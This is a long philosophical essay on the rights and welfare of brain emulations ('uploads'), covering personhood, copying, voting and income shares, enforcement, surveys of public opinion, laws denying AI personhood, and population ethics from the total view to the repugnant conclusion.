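The copy who wants to ring her brother could ring him if she had a right to go on running. Somebody would then have to provide the hardware, and her host, her original and the taxpayers could each say that someone else should. Most of the rights that would make an upload free raise a similar problem, because the law also grants them to every copy she makes of herself.

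### What separates a free upload from an owned one

| Right | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Legal personhood | Someone else signing her contracts, keeping her earnings and deciding whether she may sue |
| Control over copying and editing | A host running ten thousand more of her, or editing out her objections |
| Keeping running, or stopping | Deletion against her will, and restoration from a backup after she has chosen to end |
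| Changing employer or host | A host holding her in a job because he holds her only file |
| A claim to income | Having to accept any terms at all to pay for her next hour of hardware |

Without personhood, an upload would depend on somebody else to enforce the other rights, as animals do under welfare law. A court can punish a farmer for beating a cow, but the cow cannot sue him, own the field or leave. An upload with the same protection would still be property, even if it never felt pain.

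Control over copying matters because pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping, as Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. They also suggest a safeguard against harmful edits. An upload would save her current state before an edit, and someone would later restart the saved version, show her how the edited one had turned out, and let her approve or veto the change. If a lawyer had removed her own boredom, for example, the saved version, who still had it, would decide whether the edit stood. But the edited lawyer may be content and want to stay as she is, so the veto protects the saved version's control over editing at the expense of the edited one's.

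An upload's right to stop would also have to include the power to have every copy of her file erased, since a host with a backup could restart her an hour after she was switched off. If her clan shared one backup, erasing it would leave the others without protection against accidents.

If uploads have the right to leave an employer, he has less reason to train them. In the earlier example, training a lawyer cost 1,000,000, or 10 for each of 100,000 copies. If one copy could repay her 10, leave with her file and copy herself freely, a rival would get a trained workforce for almost nothing. Bostrom and Shulman accept that the law might have to stop copies from selling valuable skills that their makers paid for. A narrower rule would let a copy leave at once and charge her more only if she then copied herself.

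Uploads might also want to give up some of these rights. Bostrom and Shulman hold that minds capable of informed consent should not work without giving it, but they do not think consent is enough, partly because one unusually compliant individual could create a vast exploited underclass by copying itself.

### Equal shares in a population that can copy itself

A guaranteed income would let uploads refuse bad work, but Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that copying would quickly exhaust the funds. To use invented numbers, suppose a country of ten million biological humans spends 400 million an hour on equal payments to everyone. Each human gets 40, twice the 20 she needs for food and rent. An upload also gets 40 but costs only 1 to run, so each new copy brings in 39 more than it costs. If 10,000 uploads arrive and their number doubles every week,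 they outnumber the humans after ten weeks, and the payment has halved to about 20. During the sixteenth week it falls to 1, which is just enough to run an upload but only a twentieth of what a human needs.

Paying according to need would not save the humans. The money that keeps one human alive for an hour keeps an upload alive for twenty hours, so a government that wanted to buy as much life as possible would spend it all on uploads.

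A party could use the same method to win elections cheaply. If an upload cost $1 an hour to run, a party that expected to lose by a million votes could run a million and one extra supporters on polling day for about $1 million an hour. The winners would control taxes, the guaranteed income and property law. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either regulate the creation of such minds or change the rule of one person, one vote.

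The blog post *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* criticizes the paper's list for adapting the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights without noticing that the Declaration's basic categories will not survive the change. This criticism is strongest for rights that depend on counting people and weaker for a right not to be tortured, which means the same thing however many copies there are.

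Shulman and Bostrom look for rules that humans would accept for themselves. They imagine a machine that turns garden waste into a baby every few minutes. Any country with a welfare system would soon restrict its use, perhaps by issuing permits or by making parents deposit enough money to support each child. If people could copy themselves, a country might also make them share their votes with their copies. Similar limits on uploads would then not discriminate against them for being made of silicon or for having started as copies.

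A deposit could protect the afternoon copy's right to keep running. By the earlier estimate, she would need about 1,040 units to run indefinitely at human speed. Suppose her original had to deposit that sum at noon and got it back if the copy willingly stopped at four. If the deposit earned nothing, the original would lose about 4 units of growth, doubling the cost of a four-hour job. If it earned the market return, the job would cost hardly more than before, but only people who could raise 1,040 units could make copies.

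*3. Uploading*, a forum post, extends family shares from votes and income to everything else. Each original biological person would have one vote, one set of human rights and one unit of moral worth, which all of that person's copies would share. This works for votes, since a family of a thousand would have the same say as a family of one, but protection from torture can't be divided among copies. It is also hard to believe that a copy's suffering would matter less each time someone made another copy.

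If all copies of one original shared a single vote, uploads could be almost powerless. Hanson forecasts that most uploads will descend from about 1,000 originals. If eight billion biological humans each kept a vote, those uploads would have about one vote in eight million, despite doing nearly all the work. The humans could then outvote them on wages, copying and deletion. If every copy had its own vote, the uploads could outvote the humans instead. Either rule is safe only if a majority cannot take away certain rights.

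Shulman and Bostrom consider several defences of humans claiming a privileged share, including that communities may favour their own members, and warn that people have used similar reasoning to justify racial oppression. Some digital minds might differ so much from ours that different treatment would be fair, but uploads do not, and many of them would be colleagues or relatives of the humans who wanted to exclude them.

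They are more hopeful about dividing resources. Giving 99.99 per cent to the minds that gain most from them and 0.01 per cent to humans would be almost ideal for someone who wants the greatest total welfare. They think this split could also be at least 90 per cent as good for ordinary humans as keeping everything, because digital minds would create so much wealth. But the economy would have to grow 10,000-fold before 0.01 per cent of it equalled today's whole output. At Hanson's pace of one doubling a month, that would take a little over thirteen months. At today's pace it would take about two hundred years, and humans who accepted the split at the start would starve long before then.

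Shulman and Bostrom think such a bargain would be harder to keep than to describe, since the digital majority could later break it. They suggest creating a large majority of contented minds who want to uphold it. With uploads, this would mean choosing to copy people who already supported the bargain, so the majority's consent would again result partly from how its members were selected.

### Who would enforce the rights?

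Rights do little to protect an upload if the person who holds her file can ignore them. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) bases his proposal on how vulnerable she would be. He uses the philosopher Vrousalis's definition, under which one person is vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs to flourish and can get it only from him, and he can withhold it as he pleases. Chomanski adds that she is less vulnerable if several independent people can supply what she needs, if she needs it less, or if rules limit his freedom to refuse.

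Chomanski then imagines a genie who makes an offer to a man called Balthasar. The genie will turn a frozen embryo into a child with good prospects, but will also implant a device that lets Balthasar change the child's moods and intelligence, or kill the child, at the press of a button. Balthasar may accept if everyone in his world always acts justly, but not if they are all sadists. Most real people are somewhere in between, so the answer depends on what would stop them from abusing the device. Chomanski thinks that whether someone may make an upload depends on the same thing.

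One remedy is a public authority that licenses hosts, inspects them and punishes offenders. But its officials would be ordinary people too, and companies that profited from uploads would try to influence who got a licence. Chomanski cites studies that found child-protection investigations had no effect on children's well-being. He also doubts that voters would bother to find out how well the authority worked.

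He would rather let uploads choose their protectors. Those who earned money could pay competing agencies and switch if one failed them. Each agency would have a reason to look for badly protected uploads, who would be potential customers. Uploads might also choose their citizenship, so that governments competed for their taxes, though he calls all these ideas schematic.

Hanson's wages would undermine the scheme. A lawyer who earns 1 an hour and costs 1 an hour to run has nothing left to pay an agency. If protection costs 0.01 an hour, a lawyer who buys it has to charge 1.01, and one who goes without can undercut her. The government could require every upload to buy protection, but that would require some of the central power that Chomanski distrusts. His evidence about child protection shows that public agencies can fail, but not that competing agencies would do better.

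Competition would help a stolen copy on a private server least, because the copy could not contact an agency. Chomanski's better idea, proposed for emulated animals that cannot sign contracts, is to let outsiders sue on an animal's behalf and keep part of the damages. This would give strangers a financial reason to look for victims, and the same rule could help a captive lawyer. Chomanski also suggests that agencies might find secret laboratories by monitoring energy use, though a single copy running slowly would be much harder to find.

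Bostrom and Shulman favour far more public control. They say society must be able to govern any hardware that can house a digital mind, including private computers, and may need something like child-protection services for such minds. To limit the intrusion, an artificial inspector could search a machine, report only whether a crime was taking place, and discard its memories of the search. If the inspector were an upload, every inspection would destroy some of a person's memories, as deleting the afternoon copy does.

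Sandberg proposed giving uploads ownership of the hardware they run on, or legal protection for it, since it is in a sense their body. Encryption or tamper-resistant machines could make abuse harder even when no official was watching. But most uploads earning a subsistence wage would probably have to rent their hardware. Even in a competitive system, somebody would need the power to inspect a host's machine and check that the host had erased the file of an upload who left.

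### What the public thinks

Biological humans would presumably write the first laws about uploads, and Caplan predicts that most of them would not see uploads as human. The closest thing to a test of this prediction is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey, which the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, began in 2021. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) report results from three nationally representative US samples from 2021 and 2023, totalling 3,500 responses. Of eleven kinds of AI, respondents showed the most moral concern for exact digital copies of human brains, with an average of 3.33 in 2021 on a scale from 1 to 5.

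That is only slightly above the midpoint, but it is some evidence against Caplan's claim that people would treat uploads like video game characters. It does not test his claim that people would treat uploads worse than other mammals. Respondents also gave up nothing by expressing concern, whereas in Hanson's economy recognising uploads could cost their employers a great deal.

Americans seem more willing to protect sentient AIs from cruelty than to grant them legal rights. In 2021, about 82 per cent agreed that sentient AIs should be protected from people who would deliberately cause them pain. Only 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI, according to Anthis and colleagues. Both questions were about sentient AI in general, so support might be higher for brain copies.

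Many people would prefer that such minds never existed. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 66 per cent of a representative sample of 1,099 US adults in late 2024 supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 58 per cent in 2021. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) found general opposition to mind uploading. Someone can oppose making uploads and still want to protect any that exist. But a ban could leave those uploads worse off, because people who ran them illegally would have a reason to hide them.

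These results depend partly on how participants are recruited. In 2024 the researchers put the same questions to 1,510 users of Prolific, a website where many psychologists find participants. The Prolific users expressed less moral concern for AI, averaging 2.51 against 2.94 in the representative sample. Studies that rely on such websites may therefore underestimate public sympathy for AI.

The psychologist Michael Laakasuo and his colleagues have studied why people disagree about uploading. Their participants read a story about a scientist who transfers his mind, neuron by neuron, to a computer. People who knew more science fiction tended to approve of the transfer, while those more sensitive to sexual disgust tended to condemn it. Participants were judging the decision to upload, so those who disapproved might still have objected to someone deleting the uploaded scientist.

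### What experts expect

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about digital minds, meaning computer systems with subjective experience. Respondents included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and seven professional forecasters. Their median estimates were a 90 per cent chance that digital minds are possible, a 20 per cent chance that someone would create one by 2030, and a 65 per cent chance by 2100. They thought brain simulations were the type of system most likely to be capable of experience, but expected the first digital minds to be machine-learning systems.

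The panel expected moderate public support for basic protection from harm within ten years of the first digital mind, but only limited support for full civil rights. They also thought the public would greatly underestimate how much pleasure or suffering these minds could experience. However, Caviola and Saad told participants to assume for these questions that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. If brain copies attract more concern than other AI, the forecasts may be too pessimistic about uploads. Caviola and Saad also acknowledge that the panel probably contained too many people who already considered the subject important.

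People can also believe that a being suffers and still deny it rights, as they do with many animals. Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, expects developers, consumers and politicians to resist acknowledging sentience if doing so would be expensive. This is a better argument for Caplan's pessimism than a general lack of empathy. It also suggests acting early, before anyone owns profitable uploads and stands to lose money by freeing them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends starting work now on institutions for the rights of digital beings.

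### Laws that deny personhood to machines

Some American states have already ruled out personhood for AI. A 2022 Idaho law denies it to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. Utah passed a similar law in 2024 with a longer list, which includes land, plants and astronomical objects. Judging by these lists, legislators were thinking at least as much about campaigns to give rivers legal rights as about AI.

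Neither law mentions emulated brains, so a court would have to decide whether an upload counts as artificial intelligence. The upload's lawyer could argue that her intelligence is human and only the hardware is artificial. The other side could reply that a program on a server is an inanimate object, even if it is a copy of a human brain.

House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, is more explicit. It would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from legal personhood, marriage and owning property. Its definition of AI includes software that can simulate human-like cognitive functions such as learning and problem solving. Emulations would do this, so the bill, read literally, would apply to uploads, even those copied from Ohio voters.

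An upload would face trouble even in states without such laws. Under the usual American legal standard, someone whose entire brain has irreversibly stopped working is dead, so a destructive scan would probably end the original's legal life. Her heirs would inherit her house, and perhaps the scan of her brain as well. She could instead leave the scan to a trust, with instructions to run it and respect the upload's wishes. But the trustees would hold the file, and if they ignored those instructions, an upload who was not a legal person could not sue them.

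## Is a world of many poor uploads better than a world of fewer rich humans?

Every right that costs employers money reduces the number of uploads they can afford to run. In the earlier example, a minimum wage of 2 halved the number of contract lawyers and left each remaining one better off. Whether that is an improvement depends on how to weigh the number of lives against their quality, and philosophers disagree about that.

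### Two worlds and three sums

Suppose World A contains 10 billion rich humans, each with a lifetime welfare of 80. World B contains the same humans, just as well off, plus 10 trillion poor uploads, each with a lifetime welfare of 1. A life at 0 contains as much bad as good, so the uploads' lives are barely worth living. These figures are invented, and the welfare of 1 is unrelated to the wage of 1 an hour in earlier examples.

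The total view ranks populations by the sum of their members' welfare. It favors World B, because the humans contribute 0.8 trillion in both worlds and the uploads add 10 trillion to World B. The average view divides the sum by the number of people. It favors World A, where the average is 80, over World B, where it is only about 1.08, although no human is worse off in World B. A critical-level view subtracts a minimum from each person's welfare before adding, so a life makes the world better only if its welfare exceeds that minimum. If the minimum is 2, each human counts for 78 and each upload for −1, so this view also favors World A.

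| Rule | World A | World B | Better world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.8 trillion | 10.8 trillion | B |
| Average | 80 | about 1.08 | A |
| Critical level of 2 | 0.78 trillion | −9.22 trillion | A |

The total view can explain why human extinction would be so much worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. As *Population Ethics* points out, civilisation might flourish for billions of years, and extinction would prevent all the welfare in them. But anyone who counts possible future humans in this way has to count possible uploads too.

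The average view also has odd results. It implies that adding uploads with a welfare of 79 would be a mistake, because the humans have 80. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) shows that the ranking can depend on creatures the choice doesn't affect. Suppose that 100 trillion animals have already lived, with an average welfare of 0. Adding the 10 billion humans would raise the average to 0.008, but adding the 10 trillion uploads instead would raise it to 0.09. If the animals' average was −1, adding 10 trillion uploads who suffered at −0.5 would be better, on this view, than adding the 10 billion happy humans.

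The verdict of a critical-level view depends on where the level is set. At 0.5, World B is much better, and at 1 the two worlds tie. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, raises a worse problem. With the level at 2, a billion people tortured all their lives, at −100 each, would count for −0.102 trillion, while the uploads count for −10 trillion, so it would be better to add the tortured people than the uploads, whose lives are worth living. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls this the Sadistic Conclusion. Parfit thought the name unfair, but could not see how such a view could be true. A milder version gives lives between 0 and 2 no value either way, so the worlds tie. But then it would not matter whether the uploads lived at 1 or at 1.9, which Parfit suggested calling the Callous Conclusion.

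### Views that do not reduce to a sum

On a person-affecting view, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. The humans lose nothing in World B, and if nobody can benefit from coming into existence, the uploads gain nothing, so neither world is better.

This does not mean that the worlds are equally good. Suppose the uploads in World B could have a welfare of 5 instead of 1. If both versions of World B were as good as World A, they would be as good as each other, yet 10 trillion uploads are better off in one of them. So someone who holds this view has to say that adding people can leave a world neither better nor worse than before, nor equally good.

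Perfectionists care most about the best things in a life, such as art, science and deep friendship. World B keeps whatever the humans achieve, and the uploads may add discoveries, so a perfectionist has little reason to prefer World A. She would object if the uploads lost their curiosity and friendships to competition and then replaced the humans.

### The repugnant conclusion

World C contains the 10 trillion uploads and no humans. On the total view it is far better than World A, with total welfare of 10 trillion against 0.8 trillion, and 800 billion uploads would have been enough for a tie. Parfit named this kind of result the repugnant conclusion. He wrote in 1984 (quoted in Arrhenius 2013, *Repugnant Conclusion*) that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though its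 members' lives are barely worth living.

Parfit started from the case of a woman who would have a healthier child if she postponed her pregnancy. He thought she ought to wait, even though she would then have a different child. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, a straightforward way to capture that judgement is to say that the best outcome contains the most of whatever makes life worth living, and this principle implies the repugnant conclusion. *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* points out that the comparison holds other values equal, so people who also care about justice or equality face the same difficulty as utilitarians.

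A series of small steps leads to the same conclusion. Many people would say that World A would be better if it had 10 per cent more people and everyone were 5 per cent worse off, because total welfare would rise by 4.5 per cent and everyone would still flourish. After 86 such steps, there are 36 trillion people, each with a welfare just under 1. If every step is an improvement, the last world is the best.

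Some philosophers accept this conclusion. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, argues that only an intuition counts against it, that several distorting influences may lie behind that intuition, such as difficulty imagining large numbers, and that theories built to avoid the conclusion have stranger consequences. Parfit replied that we can understand the belief that no number of barely good lives would be enough, even if we can't picture large numbers. *Mediocre masses are not what's repugnant* raises the possibility that the aversion reflects the disregard that rich people already show for anyone living near subsistence. In a poll on what repelled readers, fewer than 4 per cent of those who saw the post voted.

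Others give each extra life less value as the number of lives grows. In *Eigenism* (2026), the weight of a person's welfare depends on her connections to others, and people who are much alike share their weight. When *M* barely happy strangers join *N* existing people, the strangers contribute a fixed amount multiplied by *M*/(*N* + *M*). That fraction is 0.999 for World B and would be 0.9999 with ten times as many uploads, so the extra 90 trillion would add almost nothing. Kent notes that discounting near-duplicates would have a similar effect if drab lives are necessarily alike. Parfit objected that such limits cannot plausibly apply to misery, because the ten-trillionth tortured person matters no less than the first, and he saw no good reason to treat happy lives differently.

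He preferred the view that many excellent lives are better than any number of much poorer ones, even though each poor life adds some value. To resist the argument by small steps, he denied that there is a precise truth about how neighbouring worlds compare. Being a doctor might be neither better nor worse than being either a fairly successful writer or a slightly more successful one, even though the more successful writer has the better life. Similarly, each of the eighty-six steps might make things no worse, even though all of them together make things much worse.

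Parfit agreed that it would be better to raise a group of people from a welfare level of 100 to 101 and add a million times as many people at 95. But this answer required him to deny that then bringing everyone to 99 would be a further improvement, even though the first group would lose 2 each and the million-times-larger group would gain 4 each. He admitted that this denial is not plausible in itself, but he found the repugnant conclusion harder to believe. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) presents such trade-offs as an impossibility theorem, under which a theory that avoids the repugnant conclusion has to accept something else that most people reject, such as the Sadistic Conclusion.

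### Would a poor upload's life be barely worth living?

Parfit described several kinds of life that might count as barely worth living, and uploads could have any of them. In one version of his world with an enormous population, people live for a single happy day or one ecstatic hour. He found this much less repugnant because it would still contain some of the best things in life. In another, people have many wonderful experiences and almost as many terrible ones. In the third, which he called Drab Z, nothing is bad but hardly anything is good. He once illustrated it with muzak and potatoes, but later thought that people like us would improve such a life by writing poems or thinking about problems. So the inhabitants of Drab Z would have to be psychologically much simpler than we are. Newly scanned uploads would not be that simple, though repeated editing might make them so.

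Short-lived copies should count for much less than 1 each. If 80 years of human life are worth 80, a year is worth 1 and four equally good hours are worth about 0.0005. Ten trillion copies that each last an afternoon would then add only about 0.005 trillion, far less than the humans' 0.8 trillion. So on the total view, we can't judge much from the number of copies until we know how long they last. On the critical-level view, each afternoon copy would count for nearly −2 even if she spent her four hours in bliss.

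Hanson thinks that poor uploads with longer lives could live well. In a passage that Caplan quotes in his first Econlib review, he expects most of their jobs to be at least modestly challenging, their entertainment to be excellent, and their poverty to carry little shame because nearly everyone would share it. They could also retire comfortably once they were no longer competitive. When asked how this future compares with life now, he said it would add trillions of uploads with lives worth living to the billions of humans who would exist anyway, and that this sounded good to him. He therefore prefers World B. He told Armstrong that anyone who thinks poor lives are not worth living must also wish that most humans and animals in history had never existed. Armstrong replied that he would rather those lives had been better than more numerous.

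A low income need not mean low welfare. *Turning the Repugnant Conclusion into Utopia* (2009), a response to Hanson's posts, suggests designing software minds to be very happy with the little computing power they get. Shulman and Bostrom similarly consider digital minds that get far more welfare from resources than humans do. If the uploads in World B had a welfare of 80, the total would be 800.8 trillion and the average would stay at 80, and hardly anyone would call it repugnant. But competition pushes wages towards running costs without pushing welfare towards any particular level. It would keep uploads happy only if happy uploads did cheaper or better work.

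It could also leave them miserable. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan writes that if uploads are conscious, their lives will be "hard, if not hellish". If each upload's welfare were −1 instead of 1, World B's total would fall to −9.2 trillion. A difference of two points, on a scale where humans score 80, would turn World B from thirteen times as good as World A into a catastrophe. Abuse of a small minority could also make the uploads' combined welfare negative. If some uploads worked under threat of pain and had a welfare of −10, while the rest had a welfare of 1, this would happen once more than one in eleven were abused.

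### What would count as evidence?

An upload's wish to keep running is some evidence that her life is good, but competition would favour workers with that wish whatever their lives were like. People can also want things they don't like, and can dread death without enjoying life.

Someone could instead ask an upload which hours she would skip if she could be unconscious for them and lose nothing else. This test probably makes lives look worse than they are, because people may want to skip an hour that is better than nothing but duller than the rest of their lives. Many people would happily skip a dull flight, but if they were going to die when it landed, they would rather sit through it than die before take-off.

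Uploads whose answers had not been shaped by an employer would provide better evidence. An uploaded lawyer who had saved enough to retire and controlled her own settings could say whether she would live her working years again. Researchers would have to ask short-lived copies too, because those who reached retirement would be the lucky ones. They could also compare activity in an upload's brain with recordings from humans in pain or at play, since a faithful emulation would have the same circuits. The comparison might reveal agony, but it could hardly distinguish a life at 1 from a life at −1. On the total view, the choice between Worlds A and B may depend on that difference, and there may be no way to measure it.

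### What if uploads feel nothing?

If uploads are not conscious, they have zero welfare on most accounts, even if they sound happy. Caplan argues in Econlib (2016) that valuing a world of trillions of AIs and no humans above the present one could then be "the greatest normative error ever made".

His case starts from the fact that we can't observe anyone else's feelings and have to infer them. Words are a poor guide. A diary contains claims to have feelings, but that doesn't make it conscious. *War and Peace* expresses more complex thoughts than a mouse does, but almost everyone thinks that the mouse is conscious and the book isn't. In another Econlib post he concludes that thoughts and feelings need a biological brain. He says that nobody could put out a fire by pouring a simulated brain over it, and that there is no more reason to expect the simulation to be conscious.

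The comparison with books is weak, because a book doesn't respond to anything and, unlike an emulation, has no brain-like processes inside it. The comparison with fire is harder to dismiss. A simulated brain isn't wet, but a simulated calculator does add, so the question is whether consciousness is more like wetness or addition.

Readers of Caplan's posts offered thought experiments on both sides of the question of whether uploads would be conscious. One imagined replacing his neurons with emulated ones, one at a time, and asked when he would stop being conscious. Another cited the philosopher Ned Block's example of a billion people in China who copy a brain's activity by sending one another radio signals. Few people believe the crowd would have a mind of its own. A third reader, commenting on Caplan's Econlib post on slavery, asked why an upload should be a perfect substitute for a human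 mind but conveniently lack consciousness. If such an upload were possible, Caplan's feelings would not be needed to explain why he talks about them, since his upload would say the same things without having any.

Consciousness might not be the only thing that matters, either. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, notes that digital minds might have few conscious experiences but strong desires, and that philosophers disagree about whether such desires would be enough to give them welfare. He forecasts that there could be billions of digital minds by 2050. However, he counts them by outward traits such as stable goals and personality, and warns that their number may be a poor guide to how much welfare is at stake.

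Caplan welcomes the enslavement he predicts because he is confident that the uploads would feel no more pain than "paper in a paper-shredder". Suppose that owning them raised each human's welfare from 80 to 90. Humanity would gain 0.1 trillion units of welfare, but if Caplan is wrong and the slaves live at −1, they would lose 10 trillion. The expected harm therefore exceeds the expected gain if the chance that they are conscious is above 1 per cent, and a puzzle about diaries does not justify 99 per cent confidence that they are not.

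The same doubt alarms Bostrom. In his Mindless Outsourcers scenario, a complex society could keep running with nobody left to feel anything. Caplan is cheerful about unconscious uploads because he expects humans to remain in charge and enjoy what the uploads make. Without those humans, nobody would benefit from the uploads' work.

### Betting the humans

World C, in which the uploads have replaced the humans, is therefore a gamble. If *p* is the chance that uploads are conscious, and each conscious upload has a welfare of 1, the expected total welfare is 10*p* trillion. This exceeds World A's 0.8 trillion only if *p* is above 8 per cent. Experts surveyed on digital minds put the chance that such minds are possible at 90 per cent, though a particular kind of upload could still lack consciousness.

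The threshold rises if conscious uploads might be miserable. Suppose their lives are at either 1 or −1:

| Chance that a conscious upload's life is good | Chance of consciousness needed to favour World C over World A |
|---|---|
| 100% | 8% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 70% | 20% |
| 54% | 100% |
| 50% or less | No chance would be high enough |

Even someone who accepts the total view and is sure that uploads are happy has no reason to prefer World C to World B, which has the same uploads plus the humans. Replacement could raise the total only by freeing resources, so on the total view the case for it is strongest for the humans who consume the most. A human who needs 20 an hour uses as much as 20 uploads, whose combined welfare would be 20 against the human's 80. But a rich human who consumes 200 an hour uses enough to run 200 uploads, and spending that on uploads instead would raise the expected total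 if the chance that they are conscious is above 40 per cent.

An expected total leaves out the claims of the people who would bear the risk. The humans in World A have lives, homes and plans, and they have not agreed to risk them. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five, and the case for killing someone to create five new people is weaker still. Uploads who already existed would have rights too, but a right to keep running would not entitle them to take someone else's house.

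The calculation also treats a small chance of an enormous gain as equal to a smaller, certain gain. By this calculation, humanity should be replaced if the chance that uploads are conscious is just above 8 per cent, even though the result would probably be a world in which nobody feels anything. With 100 trillion uploads the threshold would fall to 0.8 per cent, and it would approach zero as the number grew. If humans stayed, they could keep studying whether uploads were conscious and create more of them later if the evidence improved. If unconscious uploads replaced them, nobody could correct the mistake, and the uploads would still report that all was well.

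## Whose values should decide?

The total view favours adding ten trillion poor uploads and the average view doesn't, so somebody has to choose a rule before arithmetic can help. People alive now could choose by their own values, which include leisure, family and, for many, having a body. They could defer to the uploads, who would live in the resulting world. Or they could look for a standard that is correct whatever either group thinks.

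### Foragers, farmers and us

In *On Disowning Descendants*, Hanson starts with parents who disown a child for refusing to fight in a war, or for working for a cigarette manufacturer. He thinks they should first ask whether patriotism or opposition to smoking is one of their core values, or only an opinion they adopted to support a deeper one. They would also be wise to study the child's life and opinions in some detail.

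Hanson gives similar advice about uploads. Foragers who lived beside farmers often condemned farming culture, and farmers later condemned industrial culture. Many must have wanted to disown descendants who took up the new ways, and we would have advised them to look closely at those ways first. Lives in the next era may differ from ours as much as ours differ from farmers'. Hanson therefore asks anyone repelled by the upload era to find out what uploads would enjoy, what they would be proud of and what they would criticise about us.

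He does not claim to know how this study would turn out. People who reject the upload era, and even fight to prevent it, may be staying true to their core values. To those who still want to disown their descendants after looking closely, he writes, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong."

The comparison is weaker as a reason to welcome uploads. The Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson on The Age of Em* (2016) treats Hanson's reminder that our own lives would have horrified people in the past as grounds for some hope, and adds that most people today would choose their way of life over that of the 1930s. But most of those people grew up with today's comforts and habits. The foragers may also have been right to complain, given how badly early farmers lived. Even if we are glad that farming won, that doesn't show that foragers should have welcomed it.

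Hanson also expects some old values to return. Econlib (2013) quotes his prediction that morality will probably become more like traditional farmers' than it is among today's rich industrial people, whose feelings he compares to foragers'. A reader, Mike Thicke, objected that Hanson seemed to be confusing a descriptive question, how our descendants will judge us, with a moral one. Hanson's prediction supports this objection, because if leaving farmer morality behind was an improvement, returning to it would presumably be a loss, and later values would not always be better.

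### Approving every change in advance

In his Slate Star Codex review, Alexander attacks a more sweeping attitude. Some people approve in advance of whatever values the future brings, reasoning that their ancestors were wrong to oppose racial equality and secularism. He once read a science-fiction story about a society much like other imagined futures, except that rape was legal and people thought it bigoted to object. Readers were furious with the author for imagining it. Alexander concludes that people who say they accept any future values are picturing values slightly more progressive than their own and refuse to discuss any others.

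Hanson's advice to look before judging still holds despite this criticism. Alexander even credits him with describing a future that would upset people who say changing values don't bother them. But Alexander wants to be free to reject the future he sees. He admits that his values are "provincial and arbitrary", and that traditionalist ancestors would have been as horrified by our era as some of us are by the era of uploads. He asks whether he may defend his values anyway, however much bloodshed or suffering it takes.

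Someone can know that a value has an accidental origin and still hold it firmly. An adoptive father knows that he would have loved a different child if the agency had called on a different day, but he would still run into a fire for the one he has. However, a slaveholder could justify his own provincial values in the same way, so we also have to ask what protecting a value would involve. Declining to create uploads overrides nobody's wishes, because the uploads do not exist yet, whereas deleting a million uploads out of distaste for their way of life would override the wishes of a million people.

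In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that Alexander leans towards forager rather than farmer values because he prizes leisure over work. Labelling a value this way does not refute it. Hanson's better answer was that most of the people we respect and celebrate are workaholics, so we should be able to find value in uploads who live for their work. This appeals to something his opponents already care about. They can answer that they admire a devoted surgeon partly for what she gave up, and that a worker selected to want only work has given up nothing.

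### What a poll of uploads would show

If uploads judge their own way of life, their verdict may depend on who was chosen to be copied. Suppose an employer offers 10,000 candidates a life of constant work at a subsistence wage, and 1 per cent accept. The employer scans those 100 people and runs a million copies of each. Years later, all 100 million uploads tell pollsters that they approve of their way of life, but the poll includes no copies of the 9,900 people who refused.

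The poll would give the same result for a much better job, even if 60 per cent of candidates would accept a job that offered a good life and only 1 per cent would accept one that offered a bad life.

| | Good life | Bad life |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates who accept | 60% | 1% |
| Uploads copied from people who refused | None | None |
| Approval in the later poll | 100% | 100% |

The strength of evidence depends on how much more likely we would be to see it if a claim were true than if it were false. Here the ratio is

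P(100% approval | good life) / P(100% approval | bad life) = 1/1 = 1

Someone who thought the two kinds of life equally likely before the poll should therefore still think so after it. She would learn much more by watching one randomly chosen candidate respond to the offer. If he accepted, the chance that the life is good would rise from 50 per cent to about 98 per cent. If he refused, it would fall to about 29 per cent.

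But selected people can be sincerely content. Monks choose the monastery, and few people would call their contentment fake for that reason. The 1 per cent may have accepted because constant work suits them, so a world full of their copies could be happy. The other 99 per cent would still have no reason to think such a life would suit them. The pollsters also couldn't tell whether people had accepted because they would love the work or because they were obedient or expected little from life.

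Complaints from these uploads would be more informative than approval, because the employer chose only people willing to accept the arrangement. If 5 per cent of the uploads came to regret it, regret would probably be more common among people in general.

Uploads' approval would count for more if they had somewhere else to go and enough to live on, because people who can't leave may stop wanting to. A commenter in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion expected that some people in a low-wage world would accept even extensive changes to their minds to avoid starvation. Researchers could instead choose people at random, regardless of their views on the work, and let those who agreed to be scanned spend a few subjective years working and a few at leisure. If most of them then chose to return to work, Hanson's view would have real support. If uploads could edit their own tastes, researchers should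 also ask the version saved before each edit, as in Bostrom and Shulman's safeguard.

### Might later minds know better?

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks of them. If they are right, uploads might know these truths better than we do, because many would be copies of exceptionally able people and their societies would have a thousand years or more to argue. Hanson has blamed disputes between generations over values partly on "moral arrogance". Peter (2005), in *Truth and Human Nature*, agrees that some of the disagreement arises because at least one side overestimates its ability to know what is best. In a dispute between us and uploads, either side could be making this mistake.

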